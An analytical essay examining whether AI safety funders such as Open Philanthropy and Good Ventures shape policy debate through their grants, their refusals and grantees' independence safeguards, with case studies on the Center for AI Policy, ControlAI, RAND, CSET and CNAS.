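The defence is that the money did not shape the agenda because grantees already held their views. This conclusion depends on three inferences. If grantees held their views before the grant, the grant did not change those views. If their views did not change, they would have said the same things without the grant. And if each of them would have said the same things, the debate as a whole would have been the same.

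The first step is mostly sound, but a grant can keep a belief in place as well as create one. Someone who was sincerely worried about AI in 2020 might have grown less worried by 2024 if their salary, colleagues and reputation had not come to depend on the worry. Their early record would show that they were worried before they were funded, but it would not show that the funding had helped keep them worried.

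The second step is weaker, because people with the same beliefs can do very different work. Without a grant, a researcher who thinks advanced AI is dangerous might teach, join a company or write about something else. The grant lets that researcher write about compute governance full time, which counts as influence even though no opinion has changed. The funder may also help shape the project. Applicants who passed the early stages of Coefficient Giving's call for proposals could "clarify and evolve" their proposals in dialogue with the staff member investigating the grant.

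The last step fails even if the other two hold. Berger's letter for Coefficient Giving gives an example from housing policy. He writes that in the early and mid-2010s, many academics already believed that zoning restrictions made homes more expensive, but almost nobody was organizing to put the issue in front of policymakers. As the program officer for US policy, Berger made small grants to groups that were, which was enough to make Open Philanthropy the new movement's largest funder. He now counts housing reforms in New York and California among its grantees' major wins. The money moved an existing belief from academia into politics without any economist having to change their mind, which is perspective filtering in a form that many people would welcome.

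Berger says in the same letter that his organization "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". If that is right, its money changed which views about AI reached policymakers. A funder that takes credit for transforming a debate can't also argue that, because its grantees are sincere, the debate would have been the same without it.

Sincerity is also different from independence. A person is sincere if they believe what they say, and independent if they could say something else without serious consequences. A think tank director who gets 70 per cent of her budget from one funder and agrees with it on everything is sincere, but neither she nor anyone else knows how independent she is until she disagrees with it. If she decides that job losses matter more than catastrophic risk, she may have to replace most of her budget before she can act on that view.

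Many grantees seem to see the danger of depending on one funder. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source, and Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered to match other donors' gifts dollar for dollar to encourage this. The reason is partly appearances, since a group working on European policy, for example, does better with identifiably European backers. But having other donors also makes it easier for a director to disagree with one of them.

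Coefficient Giving acknowledges in the same essay that much of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from it and Good Ventures, and that other funders could correct their blind spots. For example, it says it was slow to act on the view that better AI systems had made technical safety research more worthwhile, and was glad that a smaller fund had already been paying for some of that work. Researchers who held this view before Coefficient did were just as sincere then as later, but they had fewer places to seek funding.

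## The case that funders shape the field by what they refuse to fund

Some of the sharpest complaints about AI safety funders come from people who share their worry about catastrophic risk. They argue that when one donor supplies most of the money, its refusals determine which groups exist, and founders and critics change their plans in advance to suit the donor. They don't think Open Philanthropy told its grantees what to write. A refusal that closes a group is a form of perspective filtering, while a founder giving up a plan because the main donor would dislike it is closer to influence, even though the donor has paid nothing.

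Refusals are harder to study than grants because funders publish lists of their grants but seldom of their rejections. Muehlhauser has said that Open Philanthropy declined the vast majority of opportunities it came across, and that most of the guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. A funder may dislike a group's position, think poorly of its work, or believe another donor would suit it better, and the rejected group may get the same short email in each case.

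### Right-of-centre groups

The clearest admission that a donor was avoiding a kind of policy work came around the end of 2024, in the forum discussion where Muehlhauser posted his list of critical statements. He was trying to correct misconceptions about what Open Philanthropy funded. He wrote that AI policy work that engages conservatives was especially urgent and neglected, and that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre groups to several funders. A reader noticed that he had not mentioned Good Ventures, the source of most of Open Philanthropy's money, among these funders, and asked whether to infer anything from the omission.

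Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures had said some time earlier that it didn't think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but he did not say which kinds. He wrote that the limits were fuzzy and might change, but were much narrower than the aversion to anything "even slightly right of center" that another forum user had described. Good Ventures did fund work that engaged Republicans, such as the Horizon fellowships. When Good Ventures didn't want to fund a proposal, his team looked for other donors and had consistently found them. He thought the main constraint was a shortage of good proposals. His team had searched for years and found only a few that seemed likely to reduce catastrophic risk enough. He therefore encouraged anyone who wanted to start such a group to apply.

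The reader who had raised the question did not blame Good Ventures for declining to fund work that conflicted with its values, but argued that such an important donor should be open about the areas it avoids. The reader reasoned that someone who cares about one of those areas might do more good by earning money to donate than by starting a group that nobody will fund. A second, harsher critic argued that outside donors were a poor substitute and that founders now had a strong reason not to work with the political right.

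The two sides traded figures, several of them guesses.

| Point in dispute | Muehlhauser | His main critic |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures' share of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced | Below 95%, with no figure of his own | About 95%, a guess; would bet on more than 90% for 2024 |
| Money from other donors for work on catastrophic risks | Tens of millions of dollars in the past year | No total |
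| Money available for right-of-centre AI policy work | Millions, maybe tens of millions, a rough estimate | No figure, but doubted that money was plentiful |
| Chance that a proposal not sent to Good Ventures finds another backer | No figure | Probably under half, a guess; 60% would be no great surprise |

The critic tested the 95 per cent figure on one large joint project that Muehlhauser had cited. Other donors were putting about $20 million a year into it. The critic credited Open Philanthropy with half of that, mostly because half was a natural round number, and compared the $10 million with roughly $600 million a year from Good Ventures. It would take three such projects to bring Good Ventures' share down to 95 per cent.

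Coefficient's later figures suggest that the guess was somewhat high. Other donors gave about $100 million through Coefficient in 2024. Compared with $600 million from Good Ventures, that puts Good Ventures' share at about 86 per cent, or 92 per cent if Open Philanthropy is again credited with only half of the outside money. Good Ventures' share was probably lower in AI governance, as the critic had acknowledged.

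Muehlhauser had also said that the other donors decline most of what his team recommends. The critic took this as proof that a group without Good Ventures would usually go unfunded, but a founder's prospects depend heavily on whether the donors decide independently. Suppose the team shows a proposal to five donors and each declines 70 per cent of what it sees. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. If all five always make the same decision, it is 30 per cent.

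One user also tried to settle the matter with data by giving an AI model a list of 151 grants Open Philanthropy made in 2024. The model found no grants to right-of-centre political organizations in the United States and eleven to left-of-centre ones, worth about 4 per cent of the money. But it counted foreign aid, plant-based food and housing reform as left-wing causes, and none of the eleven grants was for AI policy. The user thought the answer about the left was poor. The result is consistent with what Muehlhauser had already conceded but adds little to it.

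His claim about a shortage of good proposals is harder to assess, because deterrence would produce the same shortage. If conservatives who might have founded an AI policy group stayed in their jobs because they heard that the largest donor was reluctant, his team would find very little even after years of searching. The critic thought the team did not know most of the people who could do this work, partly because of the team's own earlier choices. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) argues that the field is short of people to assess grants, and names five organizations that could absorb another $10 million. Its author describes the list as offhand, and the five are established research, training and journalism groups, so the list is weak evidence about whether good conservative proposals exist.

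Better evidence comes from Coefficient Giving itself. In October 2025 it told prospective donors that some conservative groups which might do helpful work on AI policy "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures". It added that it could typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as whatever Good Ventures' next dollar of AI safety funding would buy. If so, Good Ventures was passing over some work that its own advisers rated above work it was paying for, and those refusals can't have been judgements of quality. The estimate also counts against the idea that money was not the constraint, since donors with plenty of it would already have funded the best of these opportunities.

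The estimate should be discounted somewhat because it appeared in an appeal for new donors and covers all of AI safety. Some of the advantage also comes from the donor's identity, since a conservative group gains credibility from a conservative backer and the same dollar from Moskovitz might be worth less to it. Even so, Good Ventures' reluctance to fund some right-of-centre groups is the only case here in which the funder's side has acknowledged a reason for refusal other than the quality of the work.

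### The cost of criticizing a donor

The same critic thought that the donor's preferences also discouraged people from speaking out. Open Philanthropy's staff seemed happy to work with people who criticized them, the critic wrote, but public criticism of Good Ventures or Moskovitz could well affect whether a grant went through. Muehlhauser had said that disagreement was normal and that his organization had funded hundreds of people who rejected major premises of its work, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk. That is a good answer to a charge against Open Philanthropy's staff, but it doesn't address the charge against the donor. Muehlhauser replied to only some of the critic's points, and not to that one.

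The critic called this an "honest best guess" and gave no example of a grant lost in this way. The guess may be wrong, but a mistaken belief about a donor can lead to self-censorship as easily as a correct one.

Even the funder's files might not show whether it rejected a proposal out of dislike or because the proposal was weak. The critic expected Open Philanthropy's estimates to be less accurate wherever Good Ventures had strong views about its own reputation, because staff who repeatedly disagree with their main donor risk losing its trust. A programme officer in that position might sincerely rate a proposal a little lower if it was awkward for the donor, and the file would then record that rating as a judgement of quality.

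### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) began lobbying Congress in June 2023 for binding rules on the most advanced AI systems. Its model bill would have required private audits and created a small government office that could block a system's release if the audit was inadequate. In May 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published an appeal for money. The group had ten staff, needed about $1.6 million a year, and had $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of that month. Soon afterwards, CAIP's *AI Policy Weekly #77* announced that the group was closing for lack of funding.

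In 2024, Green-Lowe wrote, several donors sent six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. It took him about 80 hours to find each new employee and one hour to raise the money for that person's salary. In 2025 CAIP's funding suddenly fell by more than half. Eight funders and individual donors, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic Ventures, turned him down or did not answer. None gave him a specific criticism of CAIP's work. Some said that other groups looked more promising, or that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer. Others had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding.

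CAIP's policies probably were not the main reason donors refused to fund it in 2025. CAIP published its model bill in April 2024, when money was still easy to raise. The April 2025 version was milder, with more use of private auditors and less bureaucracy to appeal to Republicans, so a donor who objected to binding rules had at least as much reason to refuse in 2024 as in 2025. This argument would be stronger if the same donors gave in 2024 and refused in 2025, but Green-Lowe does not say whether they did.

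There were also ordinary reasons to doubt CAIP. Thomas Larsen, a co-founder who was well connected in AI safety, left in spring 2024, less than a year after it started. A former employee later acknowledged that CAIP had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them. His admission deserves some weight because he was on CAIP's side and had first blamed funders' hostility to advocacy. He changed his mind in part because people who knew the funders put most of the blame on CAIP.

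The remark about politics suggests that funders also refuse to fund a method, direct advocacy. The same former employee roughly estimates that less than 3 per cent of AI safety money goes to direct advocacy, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 15 per cent. US law partly explains this. CAIP was a social welfare organization, so its donors got no tax deduction, and many foundations can't easily give to such groups. Open Philanthropy had nonetheless recommended a large grant from Good Ventures to one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation. Green-Lowe describes that group as focused on moderate bills, such as more funding for the agency that writes voluntary AI standards. A funder could choose Americans for Responsible Innovation over CAIP either because it preferred moderate policies or because it thought the group was better run.

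One major donor's method of assessing advocacy shows how the two motives can merge. The donor told Green-Lowe that it estimated how much good a group's proposed laws would do and then asked how close they had come to passing. Suppose an ambitious bill would do ten times as much good as a modest one. If the donor gives the ambitious bill a 1 per cent chance of passing and the modest bill a 20 per cent chance, the modest bill scores twice as high. If the donor raises the ambitious bill's chance to 3 per cent, the ambitious bill scores higher. Congress passed very few laws in those two years, so there was little to base such percentages on. A donor who found mandatory audits unrealistic would have scored CAIP poorly and could honestly have called the result a judgement of effectiveness.

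The eight refusals were probably not eight independent judgements, because some donors relied on what others had told them. One reader of the appeal reasoned that the big funders had seen the same strong case and still weren't paying, so he or she should stay out too. This is the situation in the five-donor example where the chance of funding drops from 83 per cent to 30. Green-Lowe could not answer objections that nobody had put to him. He wrote that he would probably have accepted the funders' judgement if they had named people he had offended or explained why his proposals were unrealistic.

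Press criticism may also have played a part. A government relations specialist who commented on the appeal suggested that coverage such as Politico's had made it riskier for prominent donors to support federal advocacy, but did not know whether this had affected CAIP's funders. If it did, reporting meant to expose donors' influence on Congress helped close CAIP, which was unusually open about its legislative goals.

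### Campaigns for a pause or a ban

Groups that want to halt the development of advanced AI ask for more than CAIP did, and some of them say that funders avoid them for that reason. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has argued that many effective altruist institutions won't fund public campaigns for a pause because they fear losing their influence with AI companies. If she is right, those institutions would turn down even a well-run campaign. But she is describing other people's motives, and she has an interest in the outcome. In 2025 her group was still looking for money, though it had more than fifteen local chapters and had held over 100 meetings with policymakers, but this doesn't show why any particular funder said no.

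A funder could also have thought a pause was out of reach. Green-Lowe, who had no reason to defend the funders, thought so too. He wrote that a worldwide moratorium would probably protect people better than audits if governments could enact and enforce it. But when CAIP raised the idea with congressional staff, it got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", so it asked for audits, which it thought were as much as Congress would listen to. By this account, CAIP narrowed its agenda because of Congress, and doing so did not help it with donors.

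Another reader of Green-Lowe's appeal suspected that funders with ties to AI companies avoid groups that might slow those companies down, but had little confidence that this explained CAIP's troubles. The reader pointed to an exception in Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who had helped fund CAIP. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund has also supported the campaign for a pause.

### Whether refused positions find other backers

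The best evidence against this whole position is that lawmakers in two countries took up a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, as Perrigo (2026) reported for TIME in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The UK bill came from ControlAI, a London nonprofit, which says in *UK ASI Draft Bill* that it drafted the text with help from a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI had a smaller role in the American bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar sponsored. Ji (2026) originally made the claim in the title of *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London*, then published a correction that quotes TIME as reporting that ControlAI "consulted on" the US bill and Wired as reporting that its American arm "provided input". ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group had shared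 a draft with congressional offices of both parties.

ControlAI did this with about three full-time policy advisers, who started with no contacts in December 2024, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), an assessment that favours giving the group more money. Sixteen months later, 125 British politicians from several parties had signed ControlAI's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill.

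Neither bill is close to becoming law. The British government said a ban was not the right approach, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that bills individual members introduce without government backing very rarely pass. The American bill was in committee in both chambers in November, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had enough staff and safety rules in place, then ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. In May 2025 Green-Lowe could hardly get congressional staff to discuss such a measure. Sixteen months later members of Congress had introduced one, so any reluctance among the largest donors did not keep the idea out of the legislature.

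These accounts include no instance of Coefficient turning ControlAI down, though, so ControlAI's case shows that a campaign for a ban can find money, but not whether a group can recover from a refusal. CAIP did not recover from one, and in nuclear policy, some think tanks closed after a major donor withdrew. Funding for a position may also come too late to matter. Green-Lowe thought that Congress had been ready to act in the spring of 2023, but that AI safety groups had no bill to offer and no lobbyists to promote one.

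The other backer was often the same person, Tallinn. Townhall's *You Won't Believe Where Bernie Sanders’ Anti-AI Bill Was Actually Written* (2026), a hostile article, quotes Wired as reporting that he supports ControlAI. He or the fund he pays for, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has therefore supported CAIP, the campaign for a pause and the campaign for a ban. His money helps groups that Coefficient won't support, but it leaves them relying on one man's judgement, and in 2025 the fund could not or did not give CAIP enough to survive. The fund's giving on AI safety also seems to be shrinking slightly, while Coefficient's has probably more than doubled.

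A group's funders do not always determine its allies. Congressman Lieu's office listed both ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation as supporters of a 2026 bill on the power to shut down dangerous AI systems. Tallinn funds ControlAI, and Good Ventures has funded Americans for Responsible Innovation. A group that loses one donor's favour can still work with groups that keep it, at least on measures that both want.

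New donors should in principle make any single refusal matter less. Longview, Macroscopic and the OpenAI Foundation are on course to give far more to AI safety in 2026 than in 2025. The extra money could make a real difference to a conservative group that Good Ventures considers a poor fit, especially if some of the new donors are conservatives. Groups that want binding limits on AI companies have less reason for hope. Longview and Macroscopic gave CAIP nothing in 2025, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI, and a ban on superintelligence would stop that company's plans.

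## What grant agreements require and what independence policies promise

Funders seldom explain their refusals, and they keep most grant agreements private. The public description of an AI policy grant is often only two or three sentences long. Anthropic was unusual in disclosing that it barred Public First Action from spending its gift on elections. Outsiders can still learn a good deal from what funders ask of applicants, from tax law, and from the policies that grantees adopt to protect their independence.

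### What Coefficient asked of applicants

Coefficient Giving described what it wanted most fully in its request for proposals on AI governance. It named six subject areas:

- technical AI governance, such as compute governance, tests of what models can do, and security against theft of a trained model
- policy development, meaning government proposals detailed enough for officials to debate and carry out
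- policies for frontier AI companies, such as incident reports, outside audits and "red lines" for scaling up models
- international governance
- law, including liability and antitrust
- strategic analysis, such as forecasts of how quickly AI will advance and studies of how it could cause a catastrophe

It would also consider exceptional proposals on other subjects, as long as they were relevant to catastrophic risks from AI.

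Applicants first filled in a form that Coefficient thought should take no more than an hour. Staff judged it mainly on whether the project could plausibly reduce the risk of a global catastrophe and whether the applicant had a good record and showed strategic judgment. Applicants who passed this stage wrote a full proposal, and staff then looked more closely at its risks, cost and scale. Coefficient wanted researchers to propose an open question with a realistic scope and give some sense of how firm the answer was likely to be. It preferred experienced people who worked at or with established institutions.

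These requirements do not favour one answer over another. Suppose three researchers apply. One expects to find that governments can enforce a reporting duty on companies that train very large models, and another expects companies to evade the duty easily. Both have a fair chance, since Coefficient said it would fund arguments that a policy was unworkable. The third wants to study how landlords use AI to screen tenants. However good her work is, she will probably fail at the first stage, because tenant screening is very unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. A few hundred decisions like these would produce a large literature on reporting duties, including plenty of honest disagreement, and very little on tenant screening.

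The criterion of strategic judgment can favor some policy views over others. Coefficient said it valued people who reason transparently and are "scope sensitive", which roughly means that they give a problem more weight the more people it affects. A civil rights lawyer who thinks a wrong to one person can matter as much as a small risk to millions might do badly on this criterion, and she might also recommend different policies from the applicants who do well.

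The call is also an incomplete guide to what Coefficient could fund. It welcomed proposals from across the political spectrum but did not mention that Good Ventures was reluctant to fund some right-of-centre groups. Coefficient advised earlier grantees to contact directly the staff member who had handled their last grant. Any pressure on a grantee to change direction, or any reassurance that it was free to disagree, would be more likely to arise in a conversation like that than in a public document.

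Coefficient has since invited work on different questions. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call, open until August 2026, for research and policy work on how advanced AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries. Coefficient expected to spend $10 million to $30 million on it and said it was not looking for new AI tools for particular health problems. A researcher whose subject did not fit the governance call might therefore have fit this one. The sum is small compared with Coefficient's spending on AI safety, but it is enough to draw many researchers to the subject.

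### The rule on lobbying

US tax law bars private foundations from earmarking grants to public charities for lobbying, meaning attempts to influence legislation. A grant earmarked this way is a "taxable expenditure," and the foundation owes a penalty tax on it. The earmark can be an oral or written agreement, according to a letter from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

The rule lets a foundation support groups that lobby. In an example from the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a charity tells a foundation that it spends a small part of its effort trying to change a state's mental health laws, and the foundation gives it general support. The grant is not taxable even if the charity later spends the money on that lobbying, because the two never agreed that it would.

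Under the IRS's *Specific project grants*, a foundation's grants to a project in a given year also can't exceed the part of the project's budget that is not for lobbying. If a charity budgets $500,000 for a project on AI audits, including $100,000 to lobby for an audit bill, the foundation can give up to $400,000.

The law therefore bans a foundation from making a grant on the agreement that the grantee will lobby. The foundation can still pay a charity's rent, even if it knows the charity supports a bill and hopes it will lobby for it. The ban weakens a common defence of funders, that their grants contain no instruction to lobby for a policy. A foundation may leave out such an instruction because it respects its grantees' independence, but the law would require it to do so anyway. The rule also doesn't restrict research topics, so a foundation can pay for a study of licensing. And it does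 not bind companies or social welfare organizations, which can give money expressly for lobbying.

### What each safeguard can block

Grantees have adopted rules of their own, which protect against different things.

| Safeguard | What it can block | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| General support | An order for a particular study | The funder declines to renew |
| Many funders | One donor's power to close the group | Most of the donors want the same thing |
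| Refusing some donors | Pressure from those donors | The remaining donors apply pressure |
| Control over publication | A donor's veto or edits | A donor pays only for certain questions |
| Peer review | Weak evidence and poor reasoning | Researchers give a sound answer to a donor's question |
| Disclosure | Secret conflicts of interest | The conflict continues in the open |

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with universities and civil society groups, relies on general support. Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google, IBM and Microsoft paid for its early years. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* says that its primary corporate funding is always for general operations, so that no company gains undue influence over its agenda or a particular programme. This is useful because it prevents Microsoft, for example, from using its regular contribution to commission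 a report on a subject that suits it. But companies also hold half the seats on the board, which approves the overall research framework, so a company that wanted to influence the agenda would have more success through its board seat than through its funding. The directors are not supposed to decide what individual projects conclude.

The word "primary" also allows other kinds of gifts. In December 2024, Partnership on AI (2024) announced that Microsoft had paid to start a fund for an international panel of experts to advise on new topics and inform the Partnership's "agenda-setting". Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer sat on the Partnership's board at the time. The announcement gives Microsoft no role in choosing the experts, and an outside panel could well make the Partnership less dependent on its corporate members. Still, this was corporate money for a specific purpose, close to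 what the general support rule is meant to protect.

Other groups, such as the AI Now Institute, take no corporate money, including from the technology companies they study. AI Now is funded by foundations, mostly through grants that aren't tied to a specific project, and it says it lets no funder dictate its areas of research or influence its findings. That promise is broader than most because it covers the choice of subject, and general support makes it easier to keep. But a foundation that worries about corporate power can still choose to fund AI Now because it already works on that subject, without having to dictate anything.

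Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of data and automation, describes a case-by-case approach to donors in its *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023). The institute began in 2013 with a gift from Microsoft and received its last grant from the company in 2017. Since January 2020 it has checked each potential donor's reputation, other grantees and the conditions attached to the money, and it rejects donors who might seem to have influence over its work. This depends on staff recognizing such donors, and they may more readily see a problem in a software company than in a foundation whose outlook they share.

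Rules on who controls the research are more common and usually narrower. The *Gift Guidelines* of New America, a Washington think tank, deny donors any influence over a project's design, methods, analysis or findings, and New America turns down money from anyone who expects otherwise. Under its *Intellectual Independence Policy*, the Institute for Security and Technology likewise keeps control of the work that sponsored projects produce. These are serious protections against a donor who wants to rewrite a report. But a project's topic is chosen before its design, and a sponsor may have helped choose it.

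### RAND in 2023

RAND has most of these safeguards, and events in 2023 tested them. In April, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny. He used the money to start a training programme in technology policy and a research fund on emerging technology and security. In May, Open Philanthropy made a second gift, for biosecurity, also for Matheny to allocate. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* puts that gift at $10 million. Open Philanthropy lists a biosecurity gift on the same terms at $14 million, which may include a later addition. In October, it gave another $10.5 million for emerging technology, bringing the total on these terms to between $26 million and $30 million.

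These gifts had almost no formal conditions, but the funder knew a lot about Matheny, who would spend the money. It praised his earlier work at a government intelligence research agency, at CSET and in the White House. In September 2023 he became a trustee of the body that helps oversee Anthropic.

By 19 April, Jeff Alstott was circulating his licensing proposal among congressional staff. He wanted Congress to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. The timing slightly supports the funder's case, because the gift came that same month and Alstott had probably begun writing a detailed proposal before any of the money could have paid for it. But a gift of this size usually takes months to arrange, and he may have known it was coming. Evidence of his views on licensing when he worked in the Biden White House, before he joined RAND, would be more informative than the date of the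 grant.

Matheny recommended licensing too, in testimony to the House Science Committee and in the *Washington Post*. Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee in September about existential risks from AI. Senator Mitt Romney said this and other testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

RAND then helped with President Biden's executive order on AI, which he signed on 30 October. The fullest account from a critic of RAND is Senator Ted Cruz's September 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. According to the letter, Matheny acknowledged days before the signing that RAND had assisted the White House, and a spokesperson later described the assistance as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz cited a Politico report that Alstott and others at RAND had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section that required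 developers of powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. He also wrote that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's September testimony.

Cruz was a hostile critic. In his letter, he wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, and he made the far-fetched claim that the order was part of a plan to censor Americans. The match with Alstott's testimony is still good evidence that RAND influenced the order, but much weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy influenced RAND. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the Biden White House, so officials there had reasons to ask for their help whoever was paying for RAND's research. The order also required developers to submit reports, not obtain licences, so the White House did not simply adopt the policy Alstott had promoted in April.

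In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Schreckinger (2023) interviewed Bordelon, who had obtained a recording of a meeting at which RAND staff raised concerns about the organization's work on AI. Some feared that RAND had become a vehicle for putting the ideas of effective altruism into policy. Their worry deserves some weight because employees know more than outsiders about how projects begin, but it is not an example of a donor changing a report. Bordelon understood that Open Philanthropy often set few conditions "beyond 'Here's the area we'd like you to focus on.'" He thought the amount of money nonetheless made critics reluctant to speak on the record.

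RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that strict guidelines "prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes". RAND's *Research Integrity* gives this claim some support, describing quality review, mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest, and open publication with the source of funding. RAND's finding on AI and biological attacks, discussed earlier, also gives it some support.

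Donors do influence which questions RAND studies. RAND's page of frequently asked questions says its topics and questions are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests". This is consistent with Hiday's statement, because a foundation can ask RAND to study whether AI makes bioweapons easier to build, and RAND can still reach an honest answer that the foundation doesn't like.

The safeguards also apply to RAND's research products, and Alstott's proposal was not one. He told the email's recipients that it was "not a RAND report". RAND says it does not advocate specific policies, yet a senior RAND scientist sent about forty congressional staffers a detailed plan for licensing that had probably not gone through the review a RAND report would. An independence policy that covers only finished reports will miss the emails, drafts and meetings through which experts exert much of their influence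 on legislation.

Having many funders protected RAND as a whole better than it protected RAND's AI work. The Quincy Institute (2025), a foreign policy think tank that studies the funding of its peers, counts $1.4 billion in funding for RAND, which works directly for the US government. RAND would easily survive losing Open Philanthropy's money, but a training programme that Matheny started with Open Philanthropy's gift might not, so the people who run it have more reason than the rest of RAND to care what the funder thinks.

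### CSET and CNAS

CSET claims more independence than RAND does. Its spokesperson, Tessa Baker, told Politico that CSET has "complete and independent discretion" over its research projects as well as its recommendations. CSET's *Funding Policy* says the agenda comes from questions policymakers ask and gaps CSET staff notice, so if CSET follows the policy, donors don't decide what it studies.

But CSET depends far more on one donor. Open Philanthropy is the only donor in the top band of CSET's donor list, for gifts of $10 million or more, and by 2021 it had given CSET $97 million. A centre in that position can have full discretion over every project and still know which projects would put its budget at risk.

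When CSET announced a renewal with a larger grant agreement, it called this a vote of confidence from its main funder, both for its work and for "its policy outcomes". That phrase is CSET's, not the funder's, and it could mean only that officials were reading its reports. Taken literally, though, it means the funder cared how the research affected policy. CSET says it does not advocate for policies, but if its renewals depended partly on policy outcomes, its staff would have had a reason to prefer topics where the outcome was likely to please the funder.

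There is also evidence on the other side. In its 2023 annual report, CSET warned that policy discussion can drift toward "groupthink" on compute and AI governance, two subjects Open Philanthropy favours, and said it would diversify its funding in 2024. If CSET were afraid of Open Philanthropy, its main donor, it would probably have chosen a different example. Its current donor list includes other large supporters, among them Google.org, the Hewlett Foundation and the Musk Foundation, each in the band from $1 million to just under $10 million.

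The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy, has a much broader funding base, with well over a hundred donors listed for the year to September 2023. Open Philanthropy is in the top band ($500,000 and above), along with the arms maker Northrop Grumman, a US Air Force office and Schwab Charitable Fund. Losing any one of these donors would hurt CNAS but probably not close it. The list slightly overstates the variety of funders, because CSET, in the next band down, got most of its own money from Open Philanthropy.

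CNAS claims "sole editorial direction and control" over its ideas, projects and publications, and it takes no institutional positions on policy. Responsible Statecraft (2021), the Quincy Institute's magazine, asked whether weapons companies gave to CNAS because they already agreed with it or whether CNAS reflected its donors' views. A CNAS official replied by pointing to this independence policy and the published list of donors. The policy is relevant only to the second possibility, since a company can choose a like-minded think tank without interfering with its editorial control.

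The rule against institutional positions has a similar gap. CNAS researchers don't have to follow an institutional position, but a funder can choose which researcher to support. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects* records a grant of $116,744 in October 2020 to support Paul Scharre's projects "related to AI and security". The description mentions neither licensing nor any other policy, and the sum was small for a Washington think tank. Such a grant is unlikely to have bought Scharre's later support for licensing, but it gave a researcher the funder had picked by name more time for his subject.

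Later grants were much larger. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* records about $5.1 million over three years from July 2022, and Good Ventures lists a further $8.3 million over three years after that. Annual support rose from about $1.7 million to about $2.8 million. Money on that scale can affect CNAS's agenda without anyone giving it instructions, because it lets CNAS hire people to work on AI who might otherwise have worked on something else or at another institution. It is hard to say whether CNAS would have expanded its AI work anyway, since Washington's interest in AI grew quickly in those years and other donors might have paid.

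### Donors without names

All these assurances are easier to assess when the donors are public. Suppose a think tank publishes a report against chip export controls and says that no donor influenced it. A reader who knows that a chip maker gave it $2 million the year before can compare the report with the group's earlier work on exports. If the gift was anonymous, the reader doesn't know which report to examine and can't test the think tank's claim, even if it is true.

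Even fairly open groups have such gaps. CSET lists anonymous donors in two of its lower donation bands, one reaching $199,999. CNAS says it acknowledges every donor, but its list includes an anonymous gift of under $5,000. More importantly, its top band includes Schwab Charitable, which manages donor-advised funds (accounts through which people give to charities), and the list does not name the account holder. Data & Society refuses gifts from donors who are anonymous to its staff but lets donors stay anonymous to the public, so its staff can look for conflicts of interest but outsiders have to trust their judgment.

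The Quincy Institute wants Congress to require nonprofits that seek to influence policy to disclose corporate, US government and foreign government donors that give more than $10,000. The rule would help reveal funding from arms makers and AI companies, but the proposal does not mention private foundations or wealthy individuals, who pay for much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. Good Ventures publishes many of its grants voluntarily, but under the proposed rule a think tank could still accept $5 million from a billionaire without naming the donor.

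## Organizations created to fit a funder's strategy

An independence policy can protect a think tank once it exists. It does little about earlier decisions, when a donor and a founder settle what a new organization will work on and who will run it. Influence is easiest to argue in these cases, because the organization might not exist without the funder. Four questions help to separate the founder's part from the funder's:

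1. *Who had the idea?* A founder who arrives with a written plan has put his or her aims on record before the donor could affect them. If the donor drew up the plan and then looked for a founder, the agenda started with the donor.
2. *Who supplied the first money?* A founder with several early backers could probably have gone ahead without any one of them.
3. *Who chose the leaders?* A donor can do this without a seat on the board, by making a grant only because a certain person will be in charge.
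4. *Did the agenda later depart from the funder's?* A group that goes its own way and keeps its grant is probably independent. Continued agreement is weaker evidence of control, since the founder may have agreed with the donor all along.

### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

CSET's first money was a five-year, $55 million grant that Open Philanthropy made in January 2019 to launch the centre (Open Philanthropy, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*). Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, for a total of about $102 million. Press accounts give a total of $97 million, with a single 2021 grant of $42 million.

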